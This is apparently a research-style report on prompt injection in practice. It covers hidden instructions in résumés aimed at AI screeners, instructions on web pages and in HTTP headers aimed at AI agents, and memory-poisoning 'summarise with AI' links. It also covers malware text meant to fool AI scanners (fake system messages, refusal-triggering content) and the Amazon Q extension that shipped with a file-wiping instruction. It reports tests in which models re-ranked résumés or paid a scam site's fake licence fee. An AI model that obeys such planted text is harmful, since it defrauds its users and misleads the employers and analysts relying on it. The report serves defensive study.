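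ManpowerGroup's figure is ten times higher. The firm may attract different applicants or count more kinds of hidden text. The Times's report does not distinguish hidden keywords from hidden instructions or harmless leftover text.

The 41% is much harder to believe, partly because Greenhouse itself found tricks in only an estimated 1% of résumés. The first figure is a share of job seekers and the second a share of résumés, so they need not match, but if two in five job seekers used the tactic, it should appear in far more than 1% of résumés. Some respondents may have thought the question covered ordinary tailoring of a résumé to a job advertisement. The breakdown by industry is also doubtful. *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the tactic was most common in IT, at 65%, while Zhang and colleagues found that the rate among technology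 workers was close to the average.

It is also unclear whether the practice is spreading. In the applicant tracking data, the share of résumés with hidden text was 0.6–0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Kingery reports the number of such résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. But their share in hireEZ's matching product fell from around 1.5% to 1.0% over those months, so a rise of that size would have to come from growth in the total number of résumés. Hidden instructions may still be becoming more common relative to hidden keywords, since they were more common in the newer of the two datasets.

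### Tests on language models

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested nine models on 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. Each model rated the candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. Hidden text raised the rating in more than 90% of cases with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini at their lowest reasoning setting. With GPT-5 mini at a high reasoning setting, the rate was 17–26%, depending on where the text was in the profile. For all the other models, the rate was between 14% and 54%.

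Against the smallest models tested, hidden keywords raised the rating in 9–23% of cases, direct instructions in 18–33%, and false statements about the job's requirements in 49–81%. Keywords, which real applicants use most, were therefore the least effective against these models. Applicants may keep using them anyway, because they are often meant for simpler matching software, which the experiment did not include.

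Mu and colleagues also tried adding one sentence that told the model to reject anyone trying to cheat. When the attack text was at the end of the résumé, this cut the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 2.1% with GPT-4o mini, but only from about 90% to 47% with GPT-5. In their comparison of defences, the added sentence also increased false rejections of honest applicants by 12.5%.

Recruiters usually compare candidates with each other. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of comparison by asking GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. One résumé contained an extra sentence, either praise for the candidate or an instruction to rank the candidate first.

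When all ten candidates had the same experience, adding either the praise or the instruction moved a résumé up about four places with DeepSeek. With GPT-4o-mini, the praise had little effect, but the instruction moved the résumé up 2.4 places on average. In another test, half of the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five. With DeepSeek, the instruction moved a less experienced candidate up 6.5 places on average, enough to take a typical one from the bottom half of the list to near the top.

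The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick, and with DeepSeek it almost disappeared once about 80% of them did. If only about 1% of real résumés contain hidden text, most applicants who try it will have few rivals doing the same, which is when it worked best.

Both experiments gave the text straight to the model, without parsing it first or having a recruiter review the output. Baxi and colleagues used only one job description, and several of the models in both studies are now old. The results show that this kind of text can manipulate a language model, but an employer's whole screening process may be harder to manipulate.

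### Whether it has worked on a real employer

Some applicants are convinced that hidden instructions have worked for them. A recent graduate told the Times that she got one interview from roughly 60 applications for psychology jobs with her normal résumé. She then added hidden prompts that ChatGPT had helped her write and got six interviews from roughly 30 more applications. One of the employers hired her. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, received five interview invitations within days of uploading a résumé with hidden instructions to the job site Indeed, although at least one recruiter rejected him after finding them.

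The graduate's results could be due to luck, even though a split at least that favourable to the second batch would occur only about once in 200 tries if both batches of applications had the same chance of success. Many thousands of people have hidden text in their résumés, so dozens or more should see such a split by luck, and those are the people likely to tell a reporter that the trick works. The two batches also went to different employers at different times. Nobody knows how many of those employers used a language model, or whether one ever read her hidden text.

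Rejections are equally weak evidence of whether hidden instructions work. Tom Oliver, a 23-year-old who got the idea from TikTok, did not get the engineering job he applied for. The recruiter, Louis Taylor, had found the hidden line when he turned all the text black, but Oliver might have been rejected anyway.

In Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms*, recruiters said that the tactic does not influence hiring software or the people using it. They may not be in a position to know. In Greenhouse's survey, 25% of American recruiters had no confidence in their AI systems, and 8% had no idea what their algorithms prioritised. Neil Gong, a co-author of the hireEZ study, told Kingery that a few years ago such attacks "would have been completely effective". His study did not test whether the attacks worked. The résumés came without records of hiring decisions, and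 the researchers chose for ethical reasons not to try the attacks on working systems.

Applicants certainly planted hidden text, and it very probably reached working AI systems. ManpowerGroup told the Times that some prompts get past its checks and are found only later, including an instruction to always rank a candidate called Adrian first. No public evidence shows that an employer's system obeyed, or that a better candidate lost a job as a result. An employer could quite easily investigate whether its system obeys hidden text by running the same résumé through it several times with and without the text, but none of the companies quoted on the practice has published such a comparison.

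### Fraud or self-defence

Applicants who defend the practice say that employers started it. "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me," Razak told the Times. Oliver argued that no person reads the applications and that he only needed a first chance. Some recruiters sympathise. In MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026), one recruiter does not blame candidates, saying that hiring systems reward people who can talk to machines over people who can do the job. Greenhouse's survey supports part of this complaint, as only 21% of recruiters were very confident that their systems were not rejecting qualified candidates.

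Other recruiters see the trick as plain dishonesty. Natalie Park, who recruits for the software company Commercetools, finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidates responsible. Recruiting News Network's *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* describes a résumé with about 1,500 characters of white text and raises particular concern about such tricks in jobs that depend on trust. Taylor found that some managers thought the trick was a stroke of genius and others thought it deceitful.

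People who call hidden text self-defence are right that automated rejection can be unfair, but hiding text mostly shifts the unfairness to other applicants. One applicant can move up a ranking only if another moves down, and the other may have faced the same opaque system. Applicants also don't need white type to list skills they really have, since the software reads black type equally well. Inventing experience in hidden text is the clearest case of fraud, because the applicant makes a false claim and hides it from the person best able to question it.

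Even so, automatic rejection is a poor response to hidden text. Tianlong Chen, another co-author of the hireEZ study, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing about the hidden text in them. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés and the evidence to a person.

Even if screeners caught all hidden text, applicants could still easily distort rankings. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) simulated applicants who openly used AI to rewrite their résumés for a specific job. A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20, and between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained claims that the original résumé did not support. After those claims were removed or replaced, more than a third of the original top five still lost their places.

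## Hidden instructions to AI agents on web pages

Hidden text on a public web page may reach any AI system that browses, whereas authors and job applicants aim theirs at one kind of reader. AI assistants now search the web to answer questions, and AI agents open pages on their own while shopping, researching or fixing code. A site owner can hide text in the same ways as in a résumé, or put it in parts of the page that browsers never display, such as HTML comments.

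Since 2024, several groups have searched the web for hidden instructions to AI agents. They found thousands of attempts by many unconnected people, for purposes ranging from jokes to fraud.

### What Kaspersky found in 2024

In August 2024 Kaspersky researchers looked for well-known injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, using three search engines and the company's own collections of scam pages and emails. *What is prompt injection?*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, reports just under a thousand pages containing such phrases. The researchers sorted the real injections among them into four groups but did not publish a count for each.

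Some of the instructions came from people seeking or offering work, and some from companies that wanted chatbots to praise their products. Others were protests against AI. Most of these were in plain view, and they were probably meant for human visitors. The rest were taunts on social networks, where users ordered suspected bots to write a poem about tangerines or draw a horse.

One instruction, written as a protest, was for the AI reading the page to delete every file on the computer. Kaspersky treated this as a joke because an AI system with both internet access and full control of a machine seemed too far-fetched. It is less far-fetched now that many coding agents can read web pages and run commands. Kaspersky also found no spam email or scam page that used prompt injection for a malicious purpose, but such cases had appeared by 2026.

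### Three reports from spring 2026

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, the first of the three, in March. It describes 12 cases from the company's telemetry and 22 techniques for building or hiding the instructions. One page had instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another had instructions to buy running shoes. Text on a copycat betting site described it as the only trusted source. Instructions on a spa's site called for only positive reviews, and those on a personal blog called for the word "cabbage" five million times.

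Palo Alto Networks rated each case by what the hidden text was meant to make an AI system do, not by its chance of success. A single hidden line telling an AI agent to delete its database therefore counts as "critical", the highest level. Of all the company's detections, 28.6% were meant to make the AI system produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past AI content moderation. The company does not give the total number of detections, so 14.2% could mean a handful of pages or hundreds.

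Its most serious case, which it first reported in December 2025, is a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden injections telling any AI system checking advertisements to approve it. The injections took different forms, including invisible type, encoded text and several languages, presumably so that at least one would get past a filter. The effort and the fraudulent product make this much better evidence of criminal intent than the cabbage request.

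In a heading, Palo Alto Networks calls the case the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertisement review, but it then writes that it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad checker. The evidence shows that somebody planted the attack, but not that any platform's checker loaded the page.

In April Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers first looked for typical phrases, then had Google's Gemini model judge whether each passage was a real attempt, and finally checked the results by hand. Most of the first matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. (Palo Alto Networks' own report opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.)

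The real injections were mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search-ranking tricks and attempts to keep AI systems away, including one that sent them to a page that never finished loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several pages with commands to delete a user's files. It judged that most of these came from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

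The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is the most quoted number from the report, but it does not show how common malicious text was, because Google published no count for any category. The rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive's monthly snapshots also vary in size, and the report does not mention adjusting for that, but the figure is still reasonable evidence that malicious text was becoming more common.

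Forcepoint, another security company, published ten examples in the same week. According to Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, two were instructions to make payments, one to delete files, one to provide a secret key and one to visit a site's administration page. The other five were meant to promote a site or its author, make the AI system refuse to answer, or otherwise change its output.

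Several of the ten look less threatening than Sewani suggests. One is a request for a poem about corn, and another has the label "AI funnies" in the code around it. The demand for a secret key comes with an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the answer in a hacking puzzle, so its author may have been trying to stop contestants from cheating. The $5,000 PayPal page is also one of Palo Alto Networks' 12 cases, so adding up the companies' lists would count it twice.

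### How many pages contain injections

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the best count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, noting that neither Google nor Palo Alto Networks had estimated how common the practice is. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. After removing tutorials, news articles and other false matches, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

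Those pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million sites. One site owner can put the same line on every page, so a count of pages can overstate how many people are involved. For example, one template asking for a story appeared on 1,463 pages across two sites. Site operators had planted about four-fifths of the injections, and most of the rest were in material that others had posted, such as job advertisements.

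Khodayari and colleagues then added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. They classified each injection under one or more purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Forbid AI systems to use personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 3,358 |
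| Expose AI bots, for example by making them use a telltale word | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The first row includes 157 injections meant to make the AI system run a command, such as one that deletes files. Together with the 13 attempts to steal data, they make up about 1% of the total. About 10% were promotional.

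Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as "offensive", but much of it seems closer to a prank or a way to deter scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk). The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction for the AI system to return random numbers. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection.

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) found a similar mix of purposes among injection attempts in headers, the technical information that web servers send with each page and browsers do not show. Andrews's company, Signals Corps, sells security for AI agents. She searched 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl and found 7,959 sites with a header written for AI systems. Almost all of these headers only pointed to other resources. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of the 30 were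 pranks. A week later, the company reported two attempts in the guidance files that 113,457 sites offer to AI systems.

### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that some companies were promoting themselves with injected instructions that a search of page text could easily miss. Many websites have a "Summarise with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. On some sites, the request also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. Several assistants can store facts about a user between conversations, so a single click could affect answers weeks later.

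Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons were marketed as a way to get more citations in AI answers.

Training a model to distrust web pages can help against hidden text on a page, but not against this attack, because the assistant receives the instruction as part of the user's own request. The user could read the full request in the link, but few people check a button's link before clicking it.

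Microsoft's only example of a poisoned memory is a demonstration with a fictional website. Its researchers saw the links in emails, but the report does not say how many people clicked one or how many assistants stored the instruction. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The companies clearly meant to influence assistants, but nobody has shown that a user received a worse recommendation as a result.

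### From a page to an agent's action

A hidden instruction can cause harm only if an AI system visits the page, the software that fetches the page passes the text to the model, and the model obeys. The system also needs a tool that can carry out the instruction, and the user may have to approve a payment or a command.

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) tested which hidden instructions reach a model by placing six in a fake council page about bin collections. The text-extraction software dropped two, one in a code comment and one in an image description, although a survey of web pages would have counted them. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, next to the collection days.

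Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey injections planted on real web pages. They took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving each model four versions of every page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 8% for small models reading plain text and 0.6% (5 of 800 runs) for commercial models such as GPT. Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it removes the clues that a passage was hidden. Some small models also gave no answer on the longer formats, which made those formats look safer than they were.

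These rates are low partly because the injections were crude. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of its browser agent, which Andrews cites, purpose-built attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without protections and 11.2% with them. The user's instructions also matter. In Andrews's tests, three Claude models in Claude Code detected commands in web headers but did not act on them by default. They carried out the commands in seven of nine runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions.

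Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) contains the most direct test of criminals' own pages. The security company found a site posing as the documentation for a Python package. Its owner had filled it with search keywords so that agents looking for help with the package would probably find it. In hidden text, the owner told the agent that buying a $3 licence key would clear an error, and the site then issued a fake key. The same person had ten code repositories linked to similar sites, including the running-shoe page on Palo Alto Networks' list.

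Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then tested it on the site with 26 models, using no real money. Two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini made the payment. A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for AI systems to rank it first. Two of the 26 models classified it as genuine under some conditions, but none did when they could compare it with the real site.

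The company describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", but it measured them in its own sandbox and found no real victim. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, so the payments may have come from earlier scams. Even a payment of the right size would not have proved that an AI agent had paid, because the site offered the same fake key to human developers.

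Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, makes clear that AI agents made the payments in Zscaler's own tests. But the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD monitor's register, describes the same research as showing unauthorised payments with "financial losses", which Zscaler did not find.

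### Whether the attack has moved from theory to practice

Much of the press coverage in 2026 reported that hidden instructions on web pages were already being used against AI agents in production. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) said that, according to Google and Forcepoint, the attack was "now being executed against production AI systems". Forcepoint encouraged this reading. Its report by Sewani ends by claiming that in every case an AI agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", and another Forcepoint page calls the report's ten examples "working attacks". But the report describes no agent that read any of the ten pages, and no test of whether one would follow the instructions. Google concluded that attackers were experimenting.

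Attackers do plant hidden instructions for AI agents on web pages. Kaspersky found no scam pages with injections in 2024, but the fake glasses and the $3 licence key are clear examples from 2025 and 2026. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools for planting these instructions. However, none of these studies documents an outsider's AI agent obeying a malicious page, or a resulting loss. Injected text did lead to a theft from a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok in May 2026, but no survey of web pages uncovered that case.

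A rough calculation suggests that these attacks may rarely succeed. If AI systems read a billion pages chosen at random from Khodayari and colleagues' crawl, about 8,000 of the pages would contain an injection. At the experiment's 1.6% rate, the systems would follow the injected instructions on about 130 of those pages, mostly by writing nonsense. Perhaps one or two of the 130 would involve a command or an attempt to steal data, and the system would still need the right tool to do damage.

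The true risk could be considerably higher, because agents do not choose pages at random and the scammers in Zscaler's report worked to appear in agents' searches. The surveys also miss some of the most dangerous text because they mostly look for well-known phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid or disguise. Their results therefore probably underrepresent serious attacks relative to jokes. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Sites can also show AI agents a different page from the one other visitors see. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, though these sites did not necessarily change the page.

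Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint took repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections, but people copying a popular joke would produce the same pattern.

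Google's report covers only the public archive. The company also runs one of the largest AI assistants, so it could check how often the assistant opened the pages known to contain hidden instructions and what the assistant did next.

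## Malware with instructions for AI analysis tools

Instructions hidden in malware are more likely to reach an AI model than instructions hidden on a web page, because security companies collect suspicious files and now often examine them with language models. Reports published between June 2025 and June 2026 describe four cases of malware containing text meant for those models. None of the reports identifies a working scanner that the text fooled.

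### How a file can address its examiner

Security companies receive far more new files than people could read, so they use triage software, which clears files that look harmless, blocks known malware and passes doubtful cases to an analyst. Conventional tools look for patterns from known malware, or run a file in a sandbox, an isolated machine where they can safely record what the file does.

Language models help work out what unfamiliar code is for, a job that used to need a person. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the report on the Skynet sample, describes how analysts adopted them. Analysts first used models to explain code recovered from compiled programs, a notoriously tedious task to do by hand. They later connected leading models directly to their analysis software so that a model could examine a file step by step, and some let the model run commands. Companies that monitor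 package registries also use models to read a new package's code and judge whether it is malicious.

Code contains a lot of text that doesn't affect what the program does, such as programmers' comments and sentences the program never displays. A model that reads the whole file also reads this text, so an attacker can put instructions for the model there without changing how the malware runs.

According to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), a scanner can fail because its model calls a malicious file clean or refuses to analyse it. A refusal lets the file through only if the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as a pass.

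### Skynet

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many companies' detection engines. The program's author had apparently named it Skynet. It contained a message telling any AI model to drop its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware.

The program was unfinished. It read a private login key and other files, but only printed them on the screen. It also set up a connection through the anonymity network Tor, apparently for later use. To avoid examination, it checked in six ways whether it was running on a virtual machine of the kind that analysts use. Check Point Research thought it might be an experiment or one component of something larger, and could only speculate about why the message was there.

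The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both continued the analysis instead of following the message. This is a small sample from one developer, and a company that scans files in bulk may use cheaper models. But the message was clumsily worded, and the researchers judged that the attack was probably not close to working.

Check Point does not report that the message fooled any deployed scanner or that Skynet infected any computer. The title of its report describes Skynet as "in the wild", and the upload shows that the file existed outside the company's own laboratory. However, the uploader could have been a victim, an analyst or the malware's author testing it.

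### eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2

The malicious npm package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 imitates the name of a popular add-on for ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, but it contains no ESLint rules. When a developer installs it, a script sends the attacker the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys.

In late 2025 Koi Security, which sells software for checking packages, reported that version 1.2.1 also contained a line of text addressed to AI scanners. The line, which nothing in the program used, told the model to forget what it knew and assured it that the code was legitimate.

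The Hacker News (2025) reports that the package first appeared in February 2024, but it is much less certain that its plea to AI scanners dates from then. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, records in *MAL-2024-1019* (2024) that an automated project identified version 1.1.6 as malicious on 20 February 2024. According to Koi, the attacker then published further versions, up to 1.2.1. OSV extended its record to every version on 2 December 2025.

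Version 1.2.1 therefore came out during those 21 months, possibly within days of the first detection. Koi does not mention whether earlier versions contained the same line, so the line could be older than version 1.2.1. These accounts do not establish whether it came before Skynet, which Check Point presented as the first attempt of its kind.

Koi reported nearly 17,000 downloads of the package across all versions, and The Hacker News reported 18,988. These figures aren't evidence that the plea to AI analysis tools worked. A developer who mistakes the package for the real add-on can install it without using an AI system, and the install script steals the same data with or without the plea.

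There is also a more ordinary explanation for how the package survived so long. Vulnerability databases had listed only version 1.1.6, so developers who installed a later version got no warning. npm had not removed any version, including the one that the databases listed. (It has since replaced the package with a harmless placeholder, which appears in Snyk's *eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2@0.0.1-security vulnerabilities*.)

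The plea's only documented effect was that Koi's software, which looks for text that tries to influence AI scanners, flagged version 1.2.1 of the package. Koi says it does not know whether the technique has fooled any security tool. This is fairly convincing, because Koi sells protection against such text and would benefit from an example of it working.

### Hades

In June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Python packages in a campaign called Hades. The campaign is related to the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, which also tampers with coding agents' settings. Some of the packages were real scientific ones, such as ensmallen, which researchers use for machine learning on graphs. Others had names one or two letters away from those of popular packages. In *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, Socket counts 60 malicious files across 37 packages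 on PyPI.

Unlike Skynet, this malware was finished. It searched developers' computers and build pipelines for credentials, including keys to cloud services, code repositories and package registries. It could then use stolen publishing credentials to release more infected packages. StepSecurity (2026), a company that secures build pipelines, also found a component that would delete the user's files if the owner of a stolen GitHub key cancelled it.

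The file containing the main malware began with a long comment aimed at AI tools. Accounts of its purpose differ. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes text about nuclear and biological weapons, intended to stop automatic analysis. OSV's *MAL-2026-5314* (2026) reports dangerous content in one of the packages, gpsea, meant to trigger safety refusals. StepSecurity instead describes instructions to ignore the code below and report the package as clean.

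The comment probably did both, because Socket describes it as a mixture of fake system instructions and material likely to trigger a model's safety rules. Zscaler's report favours the explanation that the comment was meant to produce a false clean verdict, but it quotes StepSecurity for this, so it adds little independent support. Schneier draws on Socket.

Attackers can use text about weapons to stop an analysis, even if the model obeys no instructions in the file. AI developers train their models to refuse to help with such weapons, so a model that finds this text may refuse to continue, even though the analyst only wanted to know whether the file was malicious. Zscaler recommends that a scanner escalate any file its model refuses to analyse and never clear it. This is a good defence because it requires no change to the model.

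No account of Hades names a deployed scanner that the comment fooled. OSV's record states that the text causes AI scanners to skip the file, but it gives no example. Zscaler lists the false clean verdict as "observed", but in context this means only that researchers observed the instruction in the file, not that a scanner gave such a verdict. Socket more carefully describes the possible effects on "weak pipelines" that pass the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted.

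There is some evidence that the comment failed. Plushcap's *Shai-Hulud Descends to Hades*, a summary of Socket's earlier report, credits Socket's AI malware detection with identifying the first 37 malicious files. If the system's language model read the comment in those files, then the comment did not stop at least one deployed AI scanner from detecting them. But the system may also use conventional checks, and the summary does not say which part flagged the files. The AI scanner findings in Socket's later report don't show whether the comment affects the scanner, because they concern a package that did not contain the file with the comment.

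It is also unclear who wrote the comment. OSV attributes the campaign to a group called TeamPCP. Zscaler is highly confident that the group was behind earlier waves of the same family of attacks, but less confident about attacks after 12 May 2026, when the group published the worm's source code for anyone to reuse.

### macOS.Gaslight

macOS.Gaslight is a program for Apple computers that gives its operator remote control of the machine. It can also collect browser data, a record of typed commands and a copy of the file in which macOS stores passwords. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and Apple added a rule against it to the Mac's built-in malware protection in early June. That update drew the attention of SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne.

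SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes malware containing 38 fake system messages, apparently meant to convince an AI analyst that its own session was breaking down. Some falsely report that its access has expired or that the computer has run out of memory or disk space, and others report that operations keep failing. The messages are formatted like the material that analysis software passes to a model, presumably so that the model will mistake them for real errors. An AI agent that believed them might cut short or abandon its analysis without reaching a verdict.

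The researchers consider this more elaborate than earlier attempts, which relied on a single block of text. Besides Skynet and Hades, they mention leaked code from the Shai-Hulud worm, which contained a string intended to stop Claude Code from analysing it. They also found signs that an AI model had written one of the scripts in macOS.Gaslight.

SentinelLABS has "high confidence" that the program belongs to a group of Mac malware aligned with North Korea. The main evidence is the name of Apple's detection rule, which places the program in the BONZAI family that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity. A related BONZAI sample also matches Apple's rule for a second family, AIRPIPE, which SentinelLABS also links to North Korea. The report does not give the evidence linking either family to the country, so readers have to rely on SentinelLABS's earlier work and judgement. The program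 also disguises itself as an Apple system service, but so do many unrelated Mac malware families.

There is no evidence that the fake messages worked. The researchers studied the program's code without access to the operator's settings, which the file does not contain. Their report identifies no victims, no scanner that aborted its analysis and no test of the messages on a model. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) states that the malware causes AI tools to misinterpret or abort their analysis, "enabling data theft". That summary, which an AI system wrote, presents the attacker's aim as a result. The program can steal data whether or not an analyst's tool stops working, although a failed analysis could delay its discovery.

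### What conventional detection still catches

Socket points out that text planted for AI models does not affect conventional detection. These methods don't follow instructions written in the file. A scanner can still search the file for patterns from known malware, measure how random its contents look to spot encrypted or compressed code, analyze the code's structure, and watch what the program does when it runs.

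Schneier and SC Media both quote Socket on this point without adding tests of their own. The reasoning is sound, but conventional tools can still miss such files for reasons unrelated to the text for AI models. In some Hades packages, the attackers hid the code that starts the malware inside a compiled component, where a check of the Python source alone would miss it. On 23 June 2026, a month after the upload, VirusTotal's conventional engines still did not detect macOS.Gaslight. Apple's rule did, but only by matching a digital fingerprint of that exact file, so changing even one character would defeat it.

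Planted text can also help defenders, as it did when Koi's software flagged the npm package. But *CASHEWS* (2026), which presents a tool that prepares JavaScript packages for an AI scanner to read, does not treat text resembling a prompt as sufficient evidence of malware. It assumes that attackers will include such text, but that many harmless packages will contain it too. Google had the same difficulty when it searched web pages for injections and found articles that quoted them.

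Few researchers have published tests of these samples' text on AI models. Check Point tried Skynet's message on two models, but the reports on the other three cases describe no similar test. *ALIBI* (2026) reports that leading models have since become much more resistant to crude commands, although its experiments show that a malicious file can still mislead an AI analyst.

The lack of known successes is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the public record contains only malware that somebody caught. If a message caused a scanner to clear a file, people would have less reason to look at that file again. When security companies learn that a file is malicious, they could check whether their AI scanner had cleared it earlier. None of the reports on these four cases describes such a check.

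## The tampered Amazon Q Developer extension, July 2025

In July 2025 Amazon released a version of its coding assistant, the Amazon Q Developer extension for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, that contained an outsider's instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported the incident on 23 July and included an account from the person who claimed responsibility. Nobody is known to have lost data, but there are conflicting explanations of why not.

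### From the first change to the first report

The extension's code is public on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so much of the attack left a public record. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, reconstructed the attack from GH Archive, which keeps records of public GitHub activity even after the originals are deleted. He published the timeline on his site, mbgsec (2025), and Zenity Labs republished it as *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. The last row below comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon cloud division that makes Q.

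| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | An account called lkmanka58 posts a complaint that Amazon Q is deceptive and useless. |
| 13 July, 19:26 | A different account adds what looks like a harmless backup file. |
| 13 July, 20:10 | lkmanka58 puts the destructive instruction into that file. |
| 13 July, 20:30 | lkmanka58 changes the build script so that the altered file will go into the released product. |
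| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0, with the malicious code. |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon's developers reverse the change to the build script. |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0, without the malicious code. |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its report. |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first security bulletin (the evening of 23 July in Seattle). |

Several news reports give a different order of events. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, wrote that researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that the company released 1.85.0 the next day. Johnivan (2025) gives the same release date in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*. That date is almost certainly wrong, because GitHub's timestamps are automatic and AWS's first bulletin already described version 1.85 as released. Tom's Hardware's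 *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* also dates the removal of the instruction to 18 July.

The difference affects how to judge AWS's response. By the news reports' dates, AWS fixed the problem within a day of learning about it and told the public at once, but by GitHub's dates, it released a clean version nearly five days before telling customers about the problem.

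### How an outsider could change Amazon's code

On 25 July, AWS explained the break-in through two bulletins. These were a revised version of its first bulletin, AWS-2025-015, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), and AWS-2025-016 (2025), which described a weakness involving CodeBuild, AWS's build-pipeline service.

Anyone can suggest a change to a public project by submitting a pull request, which the project's maintainers then accept or reject. Many projects test each pull request automatically before a person has read it, and testing code usually means running it. According to AWS, an outsider's code could then search the build environment's memory for the access token that CodeBuild used to connect to GitHub. The token for the Q extension had broader permissions than it should have, so the attacker could use it to add code directly to the project.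 The next release automatically included that code.

According to AWS, the attacker used the pull request only to steal the token, and the theft didn't require anyone to approve the request. Much of the commentary therefore wrongly focused on code review. The AWS commentator Corey Quinn, writing in Last Week in AWS, described the attack as a malicious pull request that Amazon merged, and Koi asked who had reviewed and approved it.

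The person who spoke to 404 Media gave a broadly similar account, which mbgsec quotes. They said they had submitted a pull request in late June from "a random account with no existing access" and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Bargury searched GH Archive for activity by lkmanka58 in the repository that June and found none. That doesn't disprove the claim, because the "random account" may have been a different one. He told The Stack that the malicious pull requests were the key missing evidence.

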